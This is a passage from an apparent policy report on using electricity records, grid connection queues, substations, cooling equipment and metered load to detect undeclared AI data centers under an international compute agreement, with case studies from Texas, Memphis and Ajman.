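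Natanz is weaker evidence against electricity monitoring than it first appears, because the site was still under construction and had no rows of running centrifuges to detect. Iran's earlier enrichment tests used small amounts of gas and would have drawn very little power. A verifier watching the grid could have noticed a new supply line to the site, but there was no steady industrial load to find.

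The North Korean case is stronger evidence. When Wood and colleagues wrote in 2008, traces of highly enriched uranium had reportedly been found on North Korean documents, but no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged. *Monitoring nuclear weapons*, on the website of the security-equipment company Decision Sciences, describes a large centrifuge facility that stayed hidden until the government gave a Stanford professor a tour in 2010. Foreign governments were already watching North Korea closely for such a facility. Whether any of them looked for it using electricity data is not public, so the case shows that the search as a whole failed, but not how much the search relied on grid data.

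In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp says that traditional intelligence, rather than international inspections, has provided the most powerful insights into Iran's nuclear program. He discusses clues such as the people involved, the heat of plutonium reactors and chemical traces of enrichment, but not electricity use. He would like to place cheap chemical sensors around a country and use weather data to trace a detection back to a few buildings or city blocks, which inspectors could then ask to enter. Electricity records could similarly show inspectors where to look for AI chips, provided the host state let them in.

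These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the public record contains only the plants that somebody eventually found or that a government chose to reveal. If other plants remain secret, the true detection rate is lower than these cases suggest, by an unknown amount.

### Cryptocurrency mines and the problem of look-alikes

Cryptocurrency miners run specialized computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles for new coins. Miners earn money only while the computers run, so a mine draws the same kind of flat load as an AI cluster.

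The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, has tried to count the country's cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified 137 sites, some as large as 500 MW, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. If the capacity figure covers every site, the average is 75 MW. The total is a little more than half the combined capacity of the 96 AI data centers in Epoch AI's worldwide catalog.

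The EIA was looking for legal businesses, most of which had no reason to hide. Its count is evidence that a government can list many computing sites on its own territory, including sites that its usual customer categories do not separate out. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could find a site whose owner wanted to keep it hidden.

The same 137 sites are also false leads for a verifier looking for hidden AI compute. A search of American utility records for steady loads of around 44 MW would turn up cryptocurrency mines, ordinary data centers, paper mills and chemical plants. Each would need a further check by satellite, through company records or in person.

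The number of candidates grows quickly as the facility being sought gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023. This is probably an undercount because company-owned and Chinese sites are missing. The estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000. A load of that size could also fit among mid-sized commercial customers, of which the United States alone has millions.

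Reeves had far fewer candidates. He picked out the atomic sites on the Soviet diagram because they had large substations that no city needed. Size alone was not enough, since another large power station in the region mainly supplied an aluminum plant. He could exclude that station because he knew what the plant made. A verifier with a good register of factories, mines and declared data centers can exclude sites in the same way. Without one, most of the large, steady loads on the verifier's list will be ordinary industry.

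Whether a site pays for its power also affects how likely it is to be found. A miner who connects to a line ahead of the meter pays nothing and doesn't appear in the customer records, but the utility still has to supply the electricity. Suppose a local line delivers 12 MW, the meters along it add up to 9 MW, and normal losses explain 0.5 MW. The utility is losing the other 2.5 MW and has a financial reason to find out where it goes.

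A site that pays its bills gives the utility no such reason. The utility records its consumption as an ordinary sale, and the accounts balance whether or not the customer is training an AI system. A state hiding its own data center could pay for the electricity, so it would have little need to steal it. The verifier would then have to investigate how the customer uses the power, using records that the state may control.

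## How early do grid connection requests reveal a new data center?

A developer who wants tens or hundreds of megawatts from the public grid must request them, and that request is often the first record of a data center in the electricity system. In Texas, developers in the current round of applications filed their studies between one and a half and six years before they are due to receive power. That would give a verifier ample time to investigate, but outsiders see little more than totals, and much of the requested power will probably never be used.

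### From first inquiry to live connection

A developer usually applies first to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and transformers can carry the new load and what it would have to build. The utility passes the largest requests to the grid operator, which checks their effect on the whole network. If the request passes these studies, the developer signs an agreement, puts down money and waits for the utility to order transformers and build a substation or a line. The grid operator then approves the site to draw power, a step engineers call energization.

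The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has published its version of these steps. It treats a single site with a peak demand above 75 MW as a large user. Until 2026 it reviewed large users' connection requests one at a time. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT had designed that process for 40 to 50 projects at once but received 225 new requests between January and mid-November 2025. As ERCOT (2026) explains, each new project could also invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it, so engineers had to repeat finished work. In June 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission approved a process in which ERCOT studies all eligible projects together, starting with a group called Batch Zero.

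To enter this group, a developer had to submit technical studies and a dynamic model, which simulates how the site's load would respond to grid disturbances. Many projects also needed evidence of a legal right to use the land, a notarized statement, and a financial guarantee. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* puts the guarantee at $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1,000 MW site.

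ERCOT will allocate power to each project year by year, from 2028 to 2032. The table below shows the number of months from each step until power arrives at two sites, one connecting at the earliest possible date and the other two years later.

| Step in the first Texas batch | Planned date | Warning if power arrives in January 2028 | Warning if power arrives in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer files studies and model | July 2026 | 18 months | 42 months |
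| ERCOT tells the developer how much power it can have | April 2027 | 9 months | 33 months |
| Developer commits money and proves site control | June 2027 | 7 months | 31 months |
| ERCOT publishes its plan for new lines and substations | Fall 2027 | About 3 months | About 27 months |

The first conversation with the utility happens even earlier, but the two companies normally keep it private. Chips may also start running some time after power arrives, because the owner has to install and test them.

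These dates have already begun to slip. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data center projects. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) lists consequences including a missed deadline for classifying projects and a pause on connecting large data centers. Delays like these lengthen the warning that a connection request gives. Obikwelu writes in *The New Large-Load Compact* that a developer may want service within one or two years while the utility needs several. A developer who brings in generators can start computing before the grid connection is ready, which shortens the warning. A site with no grid connection at all generally falls outside ERCOT's process.

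Size thresholds matter as much as timing. The 55 to 73 MW site estimated earlier for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would be just under the Texas threshold, and a site built for 10²⁵ FLOP would be far below it. Both would still have to ask a utility for power, but their requests would look like those of many factories and would stay off the list that gets the most scrutiny.

### What outsiders can read

ERCOT publishes a monthly report on its queue of grid connection requests. Under the rule set out in ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2025), it groups requests by pricing zone, utility, type of load, size range, status and requested start date, and keeps customer data confidential. A reader can learn that a certain utility has data center requests in a certain size range with requested start dates in 2029, but the report doesn't give names or addresses.

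The first draft of the rule, in ERCOT's *Nodal Protocol Revision Request* (2025), also listed "Location" among the details to publish. Two weeks later, Google's representative objected in *NPRR Comments* (Matos, 2025) that the term was ambiguous and might expose commercially sensitive plans. The word was gone by April, but the committee adopted wording from another company, Reliant, according to ERCOT (2025), so Google's objection may not have been the reason. The version that regulators approved omits location, the detail a verifier would most like to have.

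The Texas audit gave much better information, but only to the authorities. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) describes a survey of more than 250 questions on topics including power supply, cooling, ownership and controlling interests. It went to 247 projects that had asked for at least 75 MW and 214 that had asked for 25 to 75 MW, so it covered projects well below the usual threshold. At 1.5 kW per chip, 25 MW is enough for about 17,000 H100s.

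ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential, then asked the developers for permission to publish them. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that about 95% of the projects had answered the survey, but only six had agreed to publication by December 3. ERCOT thought developers were worried about revealing exact locations, so it offered to publish the county instead of the coordinates.

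A national regulator could therefore compare hundreds of planned sites with the declarations made under an AI agreement. An outside researcher or a foreign service without access to the answers could compare only the handful whose developers volunteered, and those developers are the least likely to be hiding anything.

### A queue several times larger than the demand

ERCOT's queue held 63 GW of requests at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. The queue reached 438 GW by June 2026 and 474 GW by late July, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served. Data centers account for nearly 90% of the queue, or around 425 GW, which is roughly fourteen times what Epoch AI estimates all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need.

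Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, reports that Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas Public Utility Commission, said of the requested load in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Many of the projects are also at a very early stage. *ERCOT Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), shows that 315 projects totaling 274 GW had no study that would qualify them for the first batch, while about 205 GW appeared to be eligible.

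Very little of the requested load is operating yet. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent tracker built from ERCOT's slides, counts 9.0 GW approved to connect and 3.9 GW operating in March 2026, when the queue stood at about 410 GW. The operating load is 0.9% of the requests, but that isn't a success rate, because most applicants had asked for power to start in later years. A fairer comparison uses the 38.1 GW in the queue in September 2022. Even if all the operating load came from those earlier requests, only about a tenth of the capacity they sought was running three and a half years later.

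National figures suggest that utilities will eventually serve more of the requested power. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* reports an analysis by Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, which found requests for 1,066 GW of grid connections for data centers across the United States. That is about 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity. Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to serving about 28% of the requested power, or some 300 GW, including the roughly 12% that already has a firm commitment.

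Duplicate requests account for much of the excess. A developer who doesn't know which utility can deliver power first may apply to several and go ahead with whichever succeeds. If a company plans one 500 MW site and applies to four utilities, their queues grow by 2,000 MW in total, and each request has on average a one-in-four chance of being the real site. In Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026), Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes this practice as routine.

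Speculators, such as investment funds and land brokers, also apply for power without having a tenant, because land with a grid connection sells for more. These applicants can't say who will use the site because they don't know.

An inflated queue weakens the most obvious test a verifier could run, which is to compare the requests with the declared sites and investigate any that don't match. Suppose the verifier has the names and addresses behind 1,000 requests of similar size, and 28% of them, or 280, will lead to data centers. The owners declare 279 of these sites but not the last one. The comparison then leaves 721 unmatched requests, 720 of which are for projects that nobody built. If the queue contained only real projects, the comparison would leave only the undeclared site.

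The verifier may also have to wait before comparing a request with the declarations. If an agreement requires owners to declare only the sites that already hold chips, a request for power starting in 2029 can't contradict a declaration made in 2026, so the verifier can only note the request and return to it later. Some phantom projects drop out each year, so the list of requests becomes more reliable as the time left before the sites open gets shorter.

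### What deposits and disclosure rules change

Utilities have begun to ask applicants for money because their other customers would otherwise pay for an unused substation. Applicants reacted strongly when Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest, began to require contracts that bind a customer to provide credit, guarantee a certain revenue and pay for any shortfall. TechRadar reports that the data center load Exelon rated as highly probable then fell from 18 GW at the end of 2025 to about 11 GW in the second quarter of 2026. The wider group of projects under study shrank from about 43 GW to 25 GW.

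If all 7 GW that left the first group were phantom projects, the chance that a given megawatt on the list belongs to a real project rose by a factor of 1.6. The improvement is probably smaller, since some developers with real plans may have moved to utilities with easier terms. Even so, deposits help a verifier because they drive out applicants who don't need the power, while a violator who does need it will pay and stay on the list. Scher and Thiergart assume a state that would spend billions to evade an agreement, and a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt would not deter it.

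In September 2026 the independent monitor of PJM, the largest American grid operator, told federal regulators that developers had already canceled or delayed 4,017 MW of data center load. PJM had included that load in its forecast, and it made up 42% of the expected growth. A planning forecast is supposed to be more selective than a raw queue of connection requests, so a verifier should expect errors even in filtered lists.

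Texas requires more than deposits. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, applicants must prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept disconnection in an emergency. According to Kern, they must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. A regulator can use these disclosures to group several entries into one project and check its owners once, instead of checking each entry separately. As Kern describes it, the rule doesn't cover duplicates filed in other states, where a developer comparing utilities may well have applied too.

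The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, doesn't set these rules for Texas. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* lists speculative and duplicate requests among FERC's concerns. For these orders, FERC defined a large load as a new industrial or commercial customer at one site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. The site for the 10²⁶ FLOP run described earlier would meet the 50 MW threshold.

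However, FERC's power is limited because states still control where customers build and how local utilities serve them. In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan for cutting off large loads that had not brought matching generation, partly because the plan intruded on state authority, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

All six operators had filed proposals by the end of November, as Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains. The proposals use similar tools, including deposits, tests of readiness and public reports on cost. Three of the details would matter to a verifier if FERC approves them:

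- PJM would keep a registry of existing large loads, record a baseline for each and study any increase above it. A queue covers only new requests, whereas this registry could also show that an old customer wants much more power.
- New York's operator would treat facilities within two miles of each other, and close together on the network, as a single load if they total 50 MW or more. Several modest buildings could then fall under the rules for one large site.
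- The operator for much of the Midwest, MISO, would run a public dashboard, and New York's would publish summaries of the grid upgrades that large loads require.

The dashboard and the summaries are meant to show who pays for new equipment, so they may reveal planned works without identifying the customer. PJM has asked for several of its changes to take effect in March 2027, so a verifier would get no information from those changes before then.

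### Shell companies and unnamed customers

Legitimate data center developers often hide their identity. A well-known buyer can push up the price of land, and competitors learn from an early announcement where the company is expanding. Developers therefore use project code names, apply through newly formed companies and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements.

The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Midlothian, a city near Dallas, had approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a large data center in May 2018. The applicant was Sharka LLC, a company formed four months earlier, and city officials declined to say who was behind it. Two months after the vote, the city revealed that it was Google. The head of the local development agency had known all along but could not say so because Google had demanded secrecy.

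Anyone who followed the city's business that May could have learned that somebody planned a data center in Midlothian, and roughly where, but not the company's name. The name matters less to a verifier looking for undeclared sites, who can check declarations against an address. The problem is that ordinary companies routinely use shell applicants, so using one is no reason for suspicion. A verifier who treated it as one would spend most of their time investigating firms like Google.

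A regulator with legal powers can ask who owns a shell company, as Texas did in its audit. But Ed Hirs, an energy economist at the University of Houston, told Texas Public Radio that developers would find the survey "very, very intrusive" and that it might drive some of them away. An AI agreement that demanded the same details from every large customer would meet similar resistance, even from companies with nothing to hide.

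### Where no queue is public

Texas is unusually open about grid connection requests. Obikwelu notes that elsewhere in the United States, practices vary by utility and region, and a grid operator may not see everything its local utilities are studying. Many countries publish no list of large connection requests. China's state-owned grid companies don't publish a queue comparable to the one in Texas.

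A verifier then has to look for other documents from the same early stage of a project. For an investigation published in July 2025, Bloomberg News reporters collected investment approvals, tender documents and company filings for data centers planned in the deserts of western China. They found that authorities in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai had approved 39 data centers in the last quarter of 2024. The developers intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, most of them in a single compound in Xinjiang. American export controls barred the sale of these chips to China.

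At 1.5 kW per chip, the plans add up to about 170 MW. Spread evenly over 39 sites, that would be less than 5 MW each, far too small for the large-load queue in Texas. The Chinese documents also stated the type and number of chips the buyers wanted, which no connection request in the published Texas reports does, so they were better evidence than a queue for identifying AI compute.

Bloomberg could not confirm that the developers had obtained the chips, or find out how they would get them. An approval, like a connection request, shows only what a developer intends to build, and a developer may have reason to exaggerate its plans to attract investors or official support. The investigation is also weak evidence that such documents would reveal a site that a government wants to hide. The developers were breaking American rules, not Chinese ones, so they had little reason to hide their plans from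 local officials. A secret state project might never appear in a public tender, so finding no documents for a region would not show that it had no hidden data centers.

The documents did give the reporters a list of sites to look at. A verifier with the same list could check satellite or aerial images to see whether anyone was clearing land, constructing buildings or bringing in a power line.

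## What do new substations and power lines show?

Before a new data center can draw 100 MW from the grid, a utility has to build equipment that is easy to see from above. An analyst can use that equipment to estimate the maximum power the site could draw. The cooling equipment around the buildings often allows a second estimate. Both methods work well at some of the largest known sites, but researchers have tested them mainly on companies that announce what they are building.

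### What 10, 100 and 1,000 MW require

A line can deliver more power with a higher voltage or a higher current. High currents need thick wires and waste energy as heat, so engineers use higher voltages for larger loads. The table gives typical arrangements, with rough figures for land.

| Load | Usual supply voltage | Current if one circuit carries it all | Grid equipment | Land for that equipment |
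|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 12–35 kV | 170 amperes at 34.5 kV | One or two local lines from an existing substation, small transformers beside the building | Very little |
| 100 MW | 115–230 kV | 250 amperes at 230 kV | A new substation with two or three large transformers, often a new line | 1–2 hectares |
| 1,000 MW | 230–500 kV | 2,500 amperes at 230 kV, or 1,150 at 500 kV | Several circuits, a switching station, ten or more large transformers | 10 hectares or more |

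A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days needs 4.4 MW, so a site built for it might not need a new substation, but a site of 55 to 73 MW, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, would probably need its own.

Planning documents often describe new substations and power lines before construction starts. Dominion (2025), Virginia's largest electric utility, lists a new 230 kV connection, Centreport, to serve a data center load above 100 MW in Stafford County. The Virginia State Corporation Commission, which regulates Dominion, records that the connection is needed because the two nearest substations don't have enough spare capacity. The commission refers to the data center company only as "the Customer".

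### Estimating what a line can carry

A high-voltage circuit has three wires, or three bundles of wires, whose currents peak at different moments. The power it carries is:

S = 1.732 × V × I

V is the voltage between any two of the wires, I is the current in each wire, and 1.732 is the square root of three. A 230 kV circuit at 1,000 amperes therefore carries 1.732 × 230,000 × 1,000 = 398 million volt-amperes, or about 400 megavolt-amperes (MVA).

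The power in megawatts is slightly lower than the figure in MVA because voltage and current don't peak at exactly the same time. If the ratio of megawatts to MVA is 0.95, a reasonable value for a large data center, the circuit delivers about 380 MW. At 1.5 kW per chip, that would supply roughly 250,000 H100s.

An analyst can often judge the voltage from the height of the towers, the spacing of the wires and the width of the cleared strip, which is about 30 meters for some new 230 kV lines in Virginia. The current is harder to judge because it depends on the type of wire and how hot the utility lets it get. Some lines planned for Virginia's data centers have paired wires rated at 1,573 MVA, which corresponds to almost 4,000 amperes. An analyst who assumed 1,000 amperes for such a line would underestimate its capacity by a factor of four, so they should find the wire's rating in a planning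 document before treating their estimate as an upper limit.

Even with the right rating, the result is an upper limit on what the customer can draw from the line, and actual use may be far lower. Utilities usually build a second circuit to keep the site running if the first one fails, so a customer with two 400 MVA circuits can count on only 400 MVA, not the combined 800. Similarly, three 60 MVA transformers total 180 MVA, but a utility that plans for the loss of one will promise no more than 120.

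Several customers may also share a line. One group of 230 kV lines planned in Virginia will supply three data center campuses, each for a different customer.

A developer may also order more capacity than its first buildings need, because substations and power lines cost little compared with chips. For one project, Dominion (2025) expected to spend $22 million on a 230 kV substation and $8 million on the line. Epoch AI's rule of thumb puts a 100 MW data center at about $3 billion, so a similar substation and line would add only about 1%. Even a finished site uses only 60–80% of its capacity on average, as noted earlier.

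### The substations at Colossus 1

xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which opened in Memphis in 2024, has become a test case for identifying grid equipment in satellite images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the site. The study was published by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that also uses satellite images to follow nuclear programs. American substations usually appear as flat gray lots with steel frames, metal conductors and box-shaped transformers. A switchyard looks similar but has no transformers, because it redirects power without changing the voltage.

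The analyst identified three substations in an image from October 19, 2025. The city's utility had published an annotated satellite image that gave the capacity of two of them, 8 MW for an existing substation and 150 MW for a planned one. The third was about the same size as the planned one, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

This agrees with the utility's statement in May 2025 that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. The utility was also building another substation to supply a further 150 MW. But the utility made this statement five months before the satellite took the image, so the analyst's estimate was not a blind test. The method also relied on comparison with a neighboring substation of known capacity, which a verifier studying a secret site may not have.

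Timing is another source of error, because a substation can look complete before it is connected. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that the third substation looked complete on September 17, 2025 but did not yet appear to be connected to the building. An image from February 2026 shows cables linking the two. An analyst who counted the substation as soon as it looked complete would have put the grid supply at 300 MW when it was still 150 MW.

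Chips can also start running before the grid equipment is ready, so an unfinished substation doesn't prove that a site is idle. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had 139 MW of computing equipment in operation on September 2, 2024. Six months later, workers had not finished connecting the first of the new substations.

A site with its own generators can use more power than its substations supply. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 now has 340 MW of computing equipment, more than the 300 MW the grid supplies. Cleanview, a commercial tracker of energy projects, estimates the site's total supply at about 500 MW, including its gas turbines.

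### How Epoch AI measures a data center

Chips need cooling whether their power comes from the grid or from on-site generators, so Epoch AI uses cooling equipment as its main physical clue when it has no direct figure for a site's power. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explains that the team wants to know a site's power first because they can then estimate its computing capacity and cost.

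Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the search for a data center usually begins with company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases, which may name only a county. The researchers then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of freshly cleared land there and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers near a Meta project they were studying in Ohio.

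The researchers distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory by looking for a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. Local permits provide details that images can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners normally need an air quality permit, and the application may list the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak load, but it is increasingly likely to be much lower at the largest AI data centers.

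Next, the researchers count the cooling units and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. They estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and calculate:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = computing power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is calculated from maximum rather than average power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

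At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit stated that the towers could handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The permit confirms the towers' capacity, but not how much of it Google uses.

Based on product specifications, Epoch AI says the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice its model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where the researchers had another value for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of that value. But they had used the same data to adjust the model, so errors at a new site may be larger. Further analysis suggests that 80% of their estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.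 For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them, even though a single data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

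Combining sources reduces the risk of such mistakes. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Estimates checked against later disclosures

Comparing an estimate with a figure the owner later publishes is a better test, and Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, allows one. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 119 air-cooled chillers there by August 22, 2025, and estimated their capacity at about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 121 chillers in its September 8 entry, also with a capacity of 200 MW.

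SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed in June for its stock market listing, reports that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". The estimates from imagery were about 5% lower. Epoch AI believes that SpaceX's power figure covers only the servers, and that network switches and other computing equipment raise the total to 239 MW. If so, the estimates were 16% too low, still within Epoch AI's usual margin. The agreement on the number of chips is weaker evidence, because Elon Musk had been posting about the cluster on social media.

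Imagery also contradicted Musk's claim in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Epoch AI's satellite image showed only 350 MW of cooling. SpaceX's filing nearly five months after Musk's claim supports Epoch AI, since it gave about one gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together.

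Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking AI compute because they make it hard to determine a site's power consumption or the number and type of its chips. Two groups estimated Colossus 2's power fairly well from visible cooling equipment, which answers part of that objection. Identifying the chips still depends on other information. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it assumes they are the ones the owner is thought to have bought in the previous quarter, but a verifier can't do this without knowing who the owner is.

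### Construction at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists' other case is a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The analyst compared announcements about it with satellite images taken between May 2024 and November 2025. Khazna, the developer, planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total.

| Khazna's announcement | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| October 15, 2024: work has begun | The outline of the site and disturbed ground were visible the day before |
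| October 2024: in operation by the third quarter of 2025 | The main building was still under construction in late August 2025 |
| April 21, 2025: the steel structures are complete | On April 3 the foundations were unfinished; the steel was only nearing completion around August |

The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The missed opening date is harder to dismiss. By April 2025, Khazna itself expected to finish the first phase only in December 2026, a date the analyst considers much more realistic.

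Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite were enough to confirm that work had started, although each pixel is ten meters across. Identifying individual pieces of equipment takes a resolution of about 50 centimeters, and recent images of that quality can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

The analyst knew where to look because the Ajman project was well documented. The earliest image, from May 2024, showed two construction yards beside a housing development, with an existing power station nearby. A verifier could not have known from what was visible then that the plot was intended for a data center.

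### When grid equipment says little

The draft treaty described earlier notes that public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as large data centers. A verifier can therefore expect to see the lines to a large AI site too, but can't tell from the lines alone whether the site is a data center or a smelter. A substation beside a data center may serve a different customer.

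Cooling equipment helps narrow down what a larger site is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten found that 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building, about the size needed for a 10 MW cluster, would be unusual. A 1 MW cluster can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW cluster needs only ordinary air conditioning.

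New grid equipment may also be missing or out of sight. Data centers can reuse industrial sites, as Colossus 1 did with a former Electrolux factory, and a site that already has a large connection, such as a closed smelter, might need no new lines. In cities, utilities often run high-voltage cables underground. Substations in the Emirates may be indoors because of the heat, and in China a plain rectangular building often covers them, although Epoch AI notes that the cables coming out are still visible. A verifier who collects images regularly has a better chance of seeing a cable trench while it is open, or a transformer before a roof covers it.

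This kind of detection is easier when a site's location is already known. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, and Epoch AI finds sites mostly from published information. Epoch's catalog now covers an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 15% in November 2025, but Epoch expects to miss obscure sites and many of those below 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state conceals a site, a verifier can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents (about 15 to 150 MW at 1.5 kW per chip), though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

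If a whistleblower or a customs record later provides an address, the verifier can use archived images to find out when the substation and the cooling units appeared. Those dates set an upper limit on how long the site could have been running on grid power, and so on how large a training run it could have completed.

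## Can metered load tell an AI data center from other large users?

A substation shows how much power a site could draw, while the utility's meter records how much it does draw. A week of meter readings is enough to rule out offices, schools and most shops, but not to distinguish an AI data center from a smelter, a cryptocurrency mine or any other customer that runs at full capacity day and night. Measurements elsewhere on the grid have also detected data centers, but mostly ones whose owners never hid them.

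### What a utility's records contain

A utility's billing file on each customer normally holds the name and address on the account, the size and voltage of the connection, a billing class and the meter readings. Meters for large customers usually record the average load every 15, 30 or 60 minutes. A 15-minute interval gives 672 readings a week.

A customer's billing class is of limited help to a verifier trying to identify a data center. Utilities group customers mainly by size, voltage and broad type, such as residential, commercial or industrial, because these affect the cost of supplying them. A data center can therefore share a class with a hospital or a shopping center. Some American utilities have begun to create separate rates for data centers, but a utility can apply them only if it knows what the customer does.

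Even a monthly bill can help, because large customers commonly pay for both the energy they use and their highest load during the month. Those two figures give the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. If a bill shows 6,900 MWh over 30 days and a peak of 10 MW, the average load was 9.6 MW and the load factor was 0.96, which few businesses that close at night come near.

### A week of load at four sites

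The table compares four customers, each with a peak load of 10 MW. The figures are illustrative, not readings from real sites. Most smelters are far larger and most cold stores are smaller, but equal peaks make the load profiles easier to compare.

| Customer | Weekday, 3 p.m. | Weekday, 3 a.m. | Sunday, 3 p.m. | Energy over the week | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data center | 9.7 MW | 9.3 MW | 9.7 MW | 1,600 MWh | 0.95 |
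| Office complex | 10 MW | 3 MW | 3 MW | 860 MWh | 0.51 |
| Aluminum smelter | 9.9 MW | 9.9 MW | 9.9 MW | 1,650 MWh | 0.98 |
| Cold store | 9 MW | 6 MW | 8 MW | 1,210 MWh | 0.72 |

The office is easy to exclude because its load falls by 70% at night and stays low on Sunday. The cold store's compressors work hardest on warm afternoons and when workers keep opening the doors, so its load also changes with the seasons. The data center's load rises slightly in the afternoon because its cooling system works harder. The data center in the table mainly trains models. One that mainly answers users' questions can have a larger daily swing because demand falls when its users are asleep.

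Aluminum smelters are the difficult case because they need a constant current to keep their metal molten, which makes their load even flatter than a data center's. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests sending inspectors to every smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data center. This is practical because most countries have only a few smelters.

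Several months of load data can help identify a new site, because owners fill a data center hall by hall and its load climbs in steps. A site with twenty halls of 5 MW, like the one Khazna planned in Ajman, could show up to twenty steps before its load levels off. An office or a cold store reaches its normal pattern much sooner. But cryptocurrency mines also grow in steps, and a smelter can start its production lines one at a time.

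A site's load factor also depends on the period over which it is measured. Epoch AI found that large AI data centers use an average of 60–80% of their capacity, so a site that reaches full capacity at least once in a year would have an annual load factor of 0.6–0.8. A verifier who screens for an annual load factor of at least 0.9 would miss this site, even though it would pass the same threshold in most individual weeks. The cold store in the table has about the same load factor as this site's annual figure.

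### How many ordinary sites look the same

A flat load is a more useful clue when fewer other customers have one. Koopmanschap and Barten work through three cluster sizes, using their figure of 1 kW per chip and the 2023 counts by Pilz and Heim.

| Hidden cluster | Continuous load | Known data centers at least this large, worldwide | Other customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
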